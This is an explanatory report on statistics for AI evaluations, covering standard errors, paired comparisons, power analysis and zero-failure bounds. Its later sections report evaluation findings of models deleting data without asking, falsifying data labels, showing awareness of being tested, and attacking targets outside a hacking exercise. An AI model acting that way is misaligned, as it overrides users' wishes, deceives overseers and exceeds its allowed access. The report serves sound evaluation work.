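# Sample allocation for estimating failure rates of AI models

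## Failure rates, differences and their sampling errors

Sample allocation is how an evaluator divides a limited number of test runs among AI models, test questions and repeated attempts. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test models by giving them tasks and grading their responses, and each run takes computing time, money or a human grader's attention. Evaluators usually want to know how often each model fails and how two or more models differ. The same runs can help estimate both, but an allocation that works well for one may not work well for the other.

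In this report, an *item* is one test question, prompt or task. A *trial* is one run of one model on one item, graded pass or fail, and a *repeat* is another answer by the same model to the same item. The *budget* is the total number of trials, or of human labels, that the evaluator can pay for. A model's *absolute failure rate* is the probability that it fails on an item picked at random from a stated population of items. The *difference* is one model's failure rate minus another's on the same population.

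The absolute failure rate is a rate per trial, so it differs from the chance of at least one failure over several attempts. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials but succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

Most of what follows uses one example. Model A fails in 4% of trials, model B fails in 2%, and the budget is 3,000 trials, 1,500 for each model. For now, we assume that the *judge* (the program, model or person that grades the answers) never makes a mistake, although real judges do, and their mistakes matter at failure rates this low.

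### The standard error of a failure rate

Score a trial 1 if the model fails and 0 if it passes, and let p be the probability of failure. The mean score is p. Since 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0, the mean of the squared score is also p. Variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, so the variance of a single trial is p − p², or p(1 − p). Adding up n independent trials gives n times that variance, and dividing the sum by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². What remains is p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one if the evaluator ran the whole test again with fresh items:

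standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Model A failed 60 of 1,500 trials, so its estimated failure rate is 4%, with a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/1,500), or 0.51 percentage points. Model B failed 30 of 1,500, so its estimated rate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.36 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 3.0% to 5.0% for A and 1.3% to 2.7% for B. Halving the width of either interval would take four times as many trials.

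When two models are tested on separately drawn items, the variances of their failure rates add, even though the rates are subtracted, because sampling error in either rate changes the difference. The standard error of the difference is therefore larger than that of either rate. For A minus B it is √(0.51² + 0.36²), or 0.62 points, and the 95% interval around the measured difference of 2 points runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. If both models answer the same items, the standard error is usually smaller.

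These intervals use the normal approximation, which is poor when trials are few or failures are rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 items contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model never fails in the sample, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. This would happen to Model B in about 13% of samples of 100 trials. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a simple Bayesian one. The choice hardly matters with the example's 1,500 trials, where Wilson's interval for B is 1.4% to 2.8%.

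A second condition is that the items are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines tests whose items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading-comprehension test, standard errors that allowed for the grouping were about three times as large as the naive ones. Similarly, 1,500 prompts built from 50 templates may carry far less information than 1,500 independent prompts.

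### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

A 4% failure rate can describe just the items in a test or the whole population they were sampled from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the broader population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because the choice of items adds error. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence for a difference in the population is inconclusive.

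*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and neither ever changes its answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions, but the result is very weak evidence that it is better on questions of that kind, because the random choice of questions moves a score by about 5 either way.

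Wang thinks the fixed reading suits only special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. This seems right for failure testing too, because an evaluator who finds that a model leaks private data on 12 of 300 prompts seldom cares about those particular prompts, which represent the ones users will send.

A third target is a fixed set of answers that a model has already produced, of which people can label only some. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. The only error comes from the unlabelled answers, so the variance carries an extra factor of 1 − n/N, where n is the number of labels and N is the number of answers. If people label 1,500 of 10,000 logged answers from model A, this factor reduces the standard error from 0.51 to 0.47 points. If they label all 10,000, the standard error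 is zero.

Describing the wider population of prompts is necessary, and harder than the arithmetic. A 4% failure rate on prompts from professional attackers means something different from a 4% failure rate on ordinary traffic. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, add that taking a plain average already assumes that every item is equally informative about the model. They also point out that test writers usually phrase each question only one way, although models are sensitive to phrasing. A standard error computed over such items reflects the variation due to the choice of questions but not the variation due to wording.

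### Variation between items and between repeats

Repeats help with only part of the error. Let p_i be the probability that the model fails on item i. Call V the variance of p_i across the population of items: some items are harder than others. Call E the average of p_i(1 − p_i): on a given item, the model sometimes fails and sometimes does not. If the evaluator draws n items and runs each one K times, the variance of the measured failure rate is

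(V + E/K)/n

Miller derives this from the law of total variance. More repeats shrink E/K and leave V alone. More items shrink both.

For pass/fail grades, V + E = p(1 − p), because V is the mean of p_i² minus p² and E is p minus the mean of p_i². With one run per item, the expression therefore reduces to the binomial formula, so an evaluator who runs every item once to estimate the population rate doesn't need to know V and E separately.

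The division between V and E matters when items are repeated or when the target is the fixed benchmark. For a fixed benchmark, the items are given, so V drops out and the variance is E/(nK). Suppose model A fails half the time on 8% of items and never on the rest. Its failure rate is still 4%, with V = 0.0184 and E = 0.0200. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for two ways of using its 1,500 trials.

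| Design | Wider population | Fixed benchmark | Binomial formula on all 1,500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 items, one run each | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 300 items, five runs each | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

In the second design, the binomial formula is wrong for both targets. For the population, it treats five answers to one item as independent. For the benchmark, it counts stable differences in difficulty between items as sampling noise.

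Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of the mistake by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts, for 15,840 graded runs. For the median model, the pooled binomial interval was about 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. Because a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems on average, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%.

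Those percentages are specific to that benchmark and its fairly low sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Miller works through a hypothetical test in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12, E is 1/6, and unlimited repeats would remove two-thirds of the variance. For rare failures, the benefit of repeats depends on whether the failures are concentrated in a few items that the model nearly always fails or spread thinly over many. One run per item is not enough to tell which. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot of two or three runs per item, which is enough to estimate V and E.

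Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove E, unless the lower temperature is what the evaluator wants to study. In the evenly spread case with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so every item becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. This removes E but triples V from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated samples of the same items can't reduce V.

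For a fixed number of trials T = nK, the population variance is (KV + E)/T, which grows with K whenever items differ. One run per item is therefore best if new items cost nothing, but they often do cost something because somebody has to write and check them. If a new item costs c_item and a run costs c_run, the best number of runs per item is √(E × c_item/(V × c_run)). Zhou and colleagues put the break-even point on the programming benchmark at an item cost of about 3.5 runs.

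### Contrasts and the square-root rule

A *contrast* is a weighted sum of rates that a design is meant to estimate. Weights of +1 on model A and −1 on model B give the difference, 2 points in the example. Weights of +1/2 and +1/2 give the average, 3%. With independent samples, a contrast with weights c_j has variance

Σ c_j² p_j(1 − p_j)/n_j

where n_j is the number of trials for model j. Squaring the weights removes their signs. The average therefore has exactly half the standard error of the difference, 0.31 points against 0.62, and any split of the budget that is best for one is best for the other. Once both models answer the same items this symmetry goes, because their results are correlated.

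The sum has a shape that turns up all over the theory of allocation: some constants a_j, each divided by a number of trials n_j, with the total N = Σ n_j fixed. Here a_j is c_j² p_j(1 − p_j). To make Σ a_j/n_j as small as possible, consider one extra trial for group j. It lowers that group's term by about a_j/n_j². If the saving were larger in one group than in another, moving a trial across would lower the total, so at the best allocation the savings are equal. That makes n_j² proportional to a_j, and hence

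n_j = N × √a_j / Σ √a_k

Choi and colleagues derive the same rule with a Lagrange multiplier. *A General Theory of Nonparametric Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2026) proves it without calculus, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives (Σ √a_j)² ≤ (Σ a_j/n_j)(Σ n_j). Since Σ n_j = N, the variance Σ a_j/n_j is at least (Σ √a_j)²/N, and it equals this minimum only when n_j is proportional to √a_j.

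For the difference between A and B, the two constants are 0.0384 and 0.0196, with square roots of 0.196 and 0.140. The best split is about 1,750 trials for A and 1,250 for B. Compared with an equal split, this reduces the standard error from 0.622 to 0.613 percentage points, which is hardly worth the trouble. The rule is worth using when the constants are far apart.

*Neyman allocation* is the rule applied to groups within one population, such as items grouped by topic or by the model's reported confidence. Group j makes up a share w_j of the population, and its scores have standard deviation S_j, which is √(p_j(1 − p_j)) for pass/fail grades. The overall failure rate is again a weighted sum, Σ w_j p_j, so a_j = w_j²S_j² and the number of trials in each group, n_j, is proportional to w_jS_j. Wójciak (2022), in *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem*, credits the result to work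 on sample surveys by Tschuprow in 1923 and Neyman in 1934. When trials cost more in some groups than in others, n_j becomes proportional to √(a_j/c_j), where c_j now stands for the cost of one trial in group j.

Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary and model A fails on 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it fails on 31%. Its overall failure rate is 4%. Drawing 1,500 prompts without regard to group estimates that rate with a standard error of 0.51 percentage points. Fixing the groups at their natural shares, 1,350 and 150, reduces the standard error to 0.45 points. Neyman allocation, which uses about 989 ordinary prompts and 511 hard ones, reduces it to 0.35. Because Neyman allocation oversamples hard prompts, the evaluator must weight the two group rates by 90% and 10%. Counting failures over all 1,500 trials without these weights would put the failure rate at about 11%.

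The calculation used failure rates that are unknown before testing, so in practice the standard deviations come from a pilot or a guess. Allocation by natural shares does not require these estimates. Choi and colleagues show that setting a_j = w_j² in the same rule gives this allocation, which minimises a worst-case bound on the error instead of the variance.

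## The case for measuring differences between models

A failure rate of 4% is hard to judge on its own because it depends on how hard the items are, how the test writer worded them and how strict the judge is. Miller argues that a model's score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. The blog post that accompanied the paper, Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), says more strongly that scores "don't have any meaning on their own". On this view, the result worth reporting is the difference between models on the same items, for example that model A fails 2 percentage points more often than model B, along with the standard error of that difference.

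People often test models to compare them, for example to choose one to deploy or to check whether a change in training helped. Miller imagines two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, competing for one job. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on two of three tests, and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the third. Miller calculates a standard error for each difference and finds that only Galleon's lead is clearly distinguishable from zero, which supports choosing Galleon even though Dreadnought won more tests.

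### Pairing and the items on which models disagree

In a *paired comparison*, both models answer the same items and the evaluator analyses the item-by-item differences. Score a failure 1 and a pass 0, and let D be A's score minus B's on one item. Then

Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

and the standard error of the difference on n shared items is √(Var(D)/n). The covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same items. Miller points out that the random variation in one model's answers is unrelated to the variation in the other's, so the covariance comes entirely from agreement about which items are hard.

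Pass/fail grades give a simpler form. D is 1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails, and 0 if both pass or both fail. Let b be the share of items on which only A fails and c the share on which only B fails. The mean of D is b − c. Because 1 and −1 both have a square of 1, the mean of D² is b + c. Hence

Var(D) = b + c − (b − c)²

This formula uses only the items on which exactly one model fails. An evaluator could therefore favour items on which the models seem likely to disagree, though that would distort each model's measured failure rate.

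Suppose A and B both fail on 1% of items. Then A alone fails on 3% and B alone on 1%, so Var(D) is 0.04 − 0.0004, or 0.0396. With 1,500 shared items, the standard error of the difference is 0.51 points, compared with 0.62 for separately drawn items, and the 95% interval narrows from 0.8–3.2 to 1.0–3.0. About 1,024 shared items would match the precision of 1,500 separate items per model, a saving of about a third of the trials. The saving depends on how far the failures overlap:

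| Items on which both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Standard error, 1,500 shared items | Trials saved by pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 2% | 0.63 points | −3% |
| 0.08% (failures unrelated) | 3.92% | 1.92% | 0.62 points | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 1% | 0.51 points | 32% |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 0.36 points | 66% |

Pairing can make the estimated difference slightly less precise if the models never fail together, but this is unlikely in practice. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. The 1% row corresponds to a correlation of 0.34, and the 2% row to 0.70, the highest possible with failure rates of 4% and 2%. Popular tests mostly measure whether answers are correct, so rare safety failures could overlap quite differently.

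Item-level results also show what makes up the difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, a few large reversals, or two systems solving different tasks. In the 1% row, A alone fails 45 of 1,500 items and B alone fails 15. In the 2% row, A alone fails 30, and B fails none that A passes. The difference is 2 points in both rows, but switching from A to B would introduce new failures only in the 1% row.

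Readers can't calculate any of this from two published scores with separate error bars, because neither bar includes the covariance. The bars may also be misleading. Arawjo complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that developers usually draw them one standard error either side of the score. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, though readers tend to assume that it almost certainly does.

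### Repeats in a paired comparison

Wang extended Miller's approach by measuring paired variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the standard error of a difference was close to the standard error of one model's score. The running example fits this pattern, since both standard errors are 0.51 points.

In Wang's paired comparisons, the variance between repeated answers was typically larger than the variance between items, because pairing removes much of the shared item difficulty but none of the randomness in the answers. Repeats can therefore improve the precision of an estimated difference between models far more than they improved the precision of single models' rates on Zhou and colleagues' programming problems. Without pairing or repeats, two typical models would have to differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be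 significant. Either technique alone reduces this threshold to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the obvious way to run more trials is to repeat them. If new items cost no more than repeats, they are still the better use of a fixed budget, just as when estimating a single failure rate.

### How many items a difference needs

*Power analysis* works out how large a test must be to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. By convention, the evaluator declares a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equal. The evaluator also wants a true difference δ to pass this bar 80% of the time. Measured differences scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. So δ has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which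 gives

n = 7.85 × Var(D)/δ²

Detecting the 2-point difference between A and B would take about 780 shared items, or 1,560 trials. With separately drawn samples, it would take about 1,140 items for each model, or 2,280 trials. If the models still disagreed on 4% of items, detecting a true difference of 1 point would take about 3,130 shared items, and half a point about 12,550.

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items, and Miller suggests on this basis that new tests should have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses a paired variance of 1/9. Two variances of 1/12 with a correlation of 0.5 give a paired variance of 1/12, so 727 items would be enough. But the example also assumes continuous scores with no randomness in the answers. With one pass/fail answer per item, and item success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the test needs about 3,630 items.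 Ten answers per item would reduce this to about 1,020.

A difference of a given number of percentage points takes fewer shared items to detect when failures are rare, because the share of items on which two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their failure rates, which is 6% for A and B. Detecting a 2-point difference between failure rates of 52% and 50%, with the same correlation of 0.34, would take about 6,500 shared items instead of 780.

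The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few disagreements. *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item test, applies a version of it with a stricter 1% false-alarm rate. For two systems that disagree on 3% of items, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 3.3 points, even though their scores can differ by at most 3 points. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, uses exact probabilities instead. With six disagreements, a test has 80% power only if the true split is about 96 to 4. A split of 75 to 25 requires about 30 disagreements for the same power. A and B have that split and would disagree on 30 of 750 items, so the exact method and the formula give nearly the same result for them.

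Many published comparisons are too small by this standard. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons among five open-weight models on four public tests. Eleven of the gaps were smaller than 2.80 standard errors, including all seven gaps of 2 points or less. This does not show that those models are equal, since 2.80 is a stricter bar than ordinary significance. It shows that tests of that size would often miss gaps of that size. The same data needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items with a paired formula than with an unpaired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.)

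Comparing several models at once requires more trials. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of simulations. In a real comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs looked significantly different, and three still did after a correction for the number of tests. Correcting for 40 comparisons requires 2.11 times as many items, according to Kotawala.

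### Items that come in groups

All these calculations assume independent items. For items that come in groups, Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors. For a paired comparison, the evaluator takes each item's difference d_i, subtracts the average difference d̄, adds up the results within each group, and squares each group's total:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ_groups (Σ_items (d_i − d̄))²)

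If the items in a group tend to err in the same direction, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

Miller's clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the naive ones on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so those questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

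These ratios are for single scores, and the ratio for a difference between two models may be smaller or larger. A paired comparison removes the effect of passages that are equally hard for both models, but not of topics on which only one model is weak. Kotawala measured this on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, for nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. For most pairs, grouping by subject had little effect. But the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, 6.6 points apart, differed mainly in certain subjects, and grouping raised the number of questions needed to establish that gap from 432 to 13,621.

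That increase is appropriate only if the evaluator wants to generalize beyond the 14 subjects. Prompt templates usually do stand for a wider range of templates. Suppose the 1,500 shared items come from 50 templates, with 30 prompts each, and the differences within a template have a correlation of only 0.05. The variance is then multiplied by 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45. The standard error of the difference rises from 0.51 to 0.80 points, which more than cancels the gain from pairing, and the 95% interval becomes 0.4 to 3.6 points.

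Bowyer and colleagues also dispute Miller's use of the normal approximation here. In their simulations of small tests, both paired and clustered intervals of Miller's type were too narrow. Bayesian intervals did better, as long as the statistical model included the groups or the pairing. For grouped items, the sample size that matters is the number of groups, so a test with 1,500 prompts from 50 templates may still count as small.

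### Errors that both models share

The case for measuring differences rests on bias as well as sampling error. If a test set is harder than real use, both models' measured failure rates will be too high. Subtracting one from the other removes some of that excess, which running more trials on the same kind of items would not do.

Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, by repeating the original method of collecting images. Models scored 11% to 14% lower on the new images, but their ranking did not change. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), who describe this result in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about absolute scores. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) also reports that changing the mix of test data affected rankings less than scores.

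The difference between two models' failure rates can change with the mix of prompts even when their ranking does not. Suppose, as before, that 10% of real prompts are hard, and that model A fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and 31% of hard ones. Model B fails half as often on each kind, at 0.5% and 15.5%. The overall rates are then 4% for A and 2% for B. On a test set with 20% hard prompts, they are 7% and 3.5%. A still fails twice as often as B, but the difference is 3.5 points instead of 2. The test set overstates A's rate by 3 points and the difference by 1.5, so only half of the error in A's rate cancels.

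Now suppose that B fails mostly on ordinary prompts, at a rate of 2.2%, compared with 0.2% on hard ones. Its overall rate is still 2%. On a test set with no hard prompts, A would fail 1% of the time and B 2.2%, so the evaluator would pick the wrong model. Leaving out the hard prompts lowers A's measured rate but slightly raises B's, so the error doesn't cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. A judge that wrongly flags one model more often than the other causes the same kind of problem.

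Real tests produce such reversals. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that changing the mix of items could reverse which of two models looked better, even when the overall ranking stayed much the same. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that two leaderboards ranking the same eight coding systems disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs, partly because of their scoring rules. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) concludes more generally that a ranking is a measurement and can be invalid for the same reasons as a score.

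For AI agents, a major source of such errors is the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. A scaffold distorts a comparison between models only if it helps some of them more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) rated how reliably nine agent tests ranked their subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every test scored at least 0.93 for ranking combinations of a model and a scaffold, but scores for ranking models apart from their scaffolds ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised these lower scores by at most 0.10. An evaluator who wants to compare the models themselves would do better to spend some trials on other scaffolds.

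### Safety thresholds

Many safety decisions depend on a limit, such as a rule that no model may be released if it fails on more than 3% of prompts. The difference between two models' failure rates doesn't show whether either model meets the limit. Suppose A and B both fail on 11% of items instead of 1%, while A alone still fails on 3% and B alone on 1%. The difference is still 2 points and its standard error is still 0.51, but A's failure rate has risen from 4% to 14% and B's from 2% to 12%. The items on which both models fail don't affect the difference, yet they may be the ones that matter most for safety.

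Shared errors also don't cancel when a model's score is compared with a fixed threshold. Hardy and colleagues point out that a task set or scaffold that shifts every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged but can move a model across a threshold. They found the scores less reliable than the rankings on all nine tests, and on several the scores' reliability stayed near zero however many tasks they assumed. Their scale compares error with the spread between models, so a low rating partly reflects how similar the models are. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer a model's level of safety from a test built to rank models.

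Some release rules are relative, such as a rule that a new version must not fail more often than the current one. A paired difference directly measures the change in failure rate, but the rate can still creep up over a series of comparisons. Suppose four successive updates each raise the failure rate by half a percentage point, so that it doubles from 2% to 4%, and the evaluator compares each version with the last on 1,500 fresh items. If consecutive versions have different outcomes on 4% of items, each comparison has only a 16% chance of detecting the rise. About half the time, all four comparisons would miss it.

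## The case for measuring each model's absolute failure rate

Whether to deploy, insure or license an AI system depends largely on how often it will fail. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, so over a million requests model A would fail about 40,000 times and model B about 20,000. An insurer needs these figures to set a premium, and a developer needs them to decide how many people should review the model's answers. Neither can calculate them from the difference of 2 percentage points alone.

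Miller objected that a model's score has no inherent meaning. That objection is fair when someone picked the test items for their difficulty, but much weaker when the items are a random sample of real use, because the measured rate then estimates how often users will see a failure.

Two models can also score about the same on an ordinary test when one fails many times more often than the other. A system that is right 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times in a million uses, while one that is right 99.999% of the time ("five nines") fails 10 times. On a test of 1,500 items, the first would typically fail once or twice and the second not at all. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on maths problems generated from templates. On one template, all three were right more than 99.9% of the time, but the least reliable failed 2.4 times as often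 as the most reliable. On another, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct failed on 0.35% of prompts, while gpt-oss-20b-low failed on none of about 100,000.

### A failure rate from a system card

A few system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, contain absolute rates. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It gave the new model each conversation up to the last turn and had it produce that turn with simulated tools. An AI monitor graded the result for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, a rate of 0.063%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks, or 0.135%.

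OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary, gives only a relative figure, "roughly half as many flags". Its readers can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra does something seriously objectionable in one task in ten or one in 1,600. With the counts, they could estimate that a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. The Wilson interval for the rate is 0.045% to 0.088%, so even with 54,218 tasks the rate is uncertain by a factor of about two.

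The rate is based on the monitor's flags rather than confirmed failures, so the monitor's mistakes could make it too high or too low. It also describes internal coding work, which OpenAI warns may differ from outside use. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could also behave differently in real use.

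Many of the card's other safety tests can't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI built them from cases that its existing models handled badly. For the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the observed mix of conversations with the previous model to estimate that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy. That leaves about 470 violations per million outputs before any other safeguards apply.

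### How many trials a rare failure needs

For a rare failure, an error of half a percentage point may be larger than the rate itself, so it makes more sense to set the precision as a share of the rate. If the 95% interval is to extend 20% of the rate either side, then

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.2p

and solving for n gives

n = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − p)/p ≈ 96(1 − p)/p

| Failure rate | Trials needed for ±20% | Expected failures |
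|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,300 | 92 |
| 2% | 4,700 | 94 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 96 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 96 |
| 0.001% | 9.6 million | 96 |

The last column shows why precise estimates require so many trials. When failures are rare, the standard error as a share of the rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so the evaluator needs nearly 100 failures, regardless of the number of passes. Measuring both A and B this precisely would take about 7,000 trials, more than twice the budget. With 1,500 trials each, the intervals are ±25% of the rate for A and ±35% for B.

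Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, produced a good example. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. The standard error is 13% of the rate for Sol and 24% for Astra, even though Apollo ran Astra 100 times as often. (All these runs concern one simulated task, so neither rate can stand for other kinds of work.)

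Some decisions need less precision than this. If the limit is 3%, 1,500 trials per model are enough in the running example to place A above the limit and B below it, since the Wilson interval is 3.1% to 5.1% for A and 1.4% to 2.8% for B. The number of trials needed depends on how far the true rate is from the limit and on how low the limit is.

### When testing finds no failures

A test that produces no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

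(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 1,500 trials, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of 3/1,500, or 0.2%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. That bound still allows 2,000 failures per million uses. Showing that a model is 99.999% reliable would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

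The 3 is for a one-sided 95% bound. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% in each tail, so its upper end is 3.7/n. The upper end of a two-sided 99% interval is 5.3/n.

An evaluator could turn the rule into a release test. For a limit of 0.1%, the model would have to complete 3,000 trials without a failure. But a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing. A larger test that allows some failures would pass this model more often. With about 19,440 trials and up to 12 failures allowed, its chance of passing rises to 82%, while a model exactly at the limit still has only a 5% chance.

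The 0.2% bound assumes that the 1,500 prompts are independent. If they come from 50 templates and the model fails either on a whole template or not at all, the evaluator has only 50 independent trials, and the bound on the share of failing templates is 5.8%. A judge that misses some failures would raise the bound further.

The bound also applies only to the population that the items came from, however large the sample. OpenAI planted vulnerable services near some very difficult hacking exercises to see whether GPT-6 Astra would attack them instead of solving the exercise, and it never did. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In these, the same model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled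 it out.

### Intervals for small counts

The normal interval is unreliable at small failure counts because it uses the measured rate to calculate the standard error. A sample that happens to contain too few failures therefore gives a rate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. The interval has no width when there are no failures and extends below zero when there are one, two or three. Bowyer and colleagues found both zero-width intervals and intervals extending below zero in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions.

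Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 items, using 100 true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Intervals based on the normal approximation and bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, both contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level implied. Both were also wider than other intervals that contained the true rate equally often. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal approximation adequate for tests with thousands of items.

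That last point doesn't hold for rare failures, where the number of failures matters more than the number of items. The simulation's rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so few are close to either end, and the results mostly concern common failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the evaluator runs 1,500 trials, the normal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time. Nearly all the misses occur in samples with no failures.

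Wilson's interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the measured one. It includes every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. For k failures in n trials, and with z = 1.96, its ends are

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(1 − k/n) + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

With no failures in 1,500 trials, this interval runs from zero to 0.26%. The Bayesian alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k failures in n trials, the probability distribution for the failure rate is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the interval runs from the 2.5% point of that distribution to the 97.5% point.

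In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, the intervals from both methods contain the true rate about 93% of the time, and Clopper–Pearson intervals contain it about 98% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson's conservatism a drawback, but an evaluator who must not understate a failure rate might reasonably prefer that method.

### Sampling where failures concentrate

Better intervals describe the uncertainty properly but don't reduce it. Kim and colleagues reduce it by drawing more of the prompts that the model is likely to fail and then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. They took nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 prompts from each. Each trial was a majority vote over 4 to 24 answers to one prompt, and ties counted as failures.

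The failures clustered around particular values. One template describes a drink made from teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio. When the water part of the ratio was 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct tended to add an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons, and these prompts accounted for 86% of its failures. On a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures involved the fraction 2/7, and on one about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35.

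The *cross-entropy method* can find such clusters without knowing them in advance. It first fills each blank in the template by drawing from the possible values with equal probability. After running the model on a batch of prompts, it calculates the share of failures in which each value appears, with weights that correct for any earlier favouring of that value. It then moves the sampling probabilities 10% of the way towards those shares and draws a new batch. Kim and colleagues used ten rounds.

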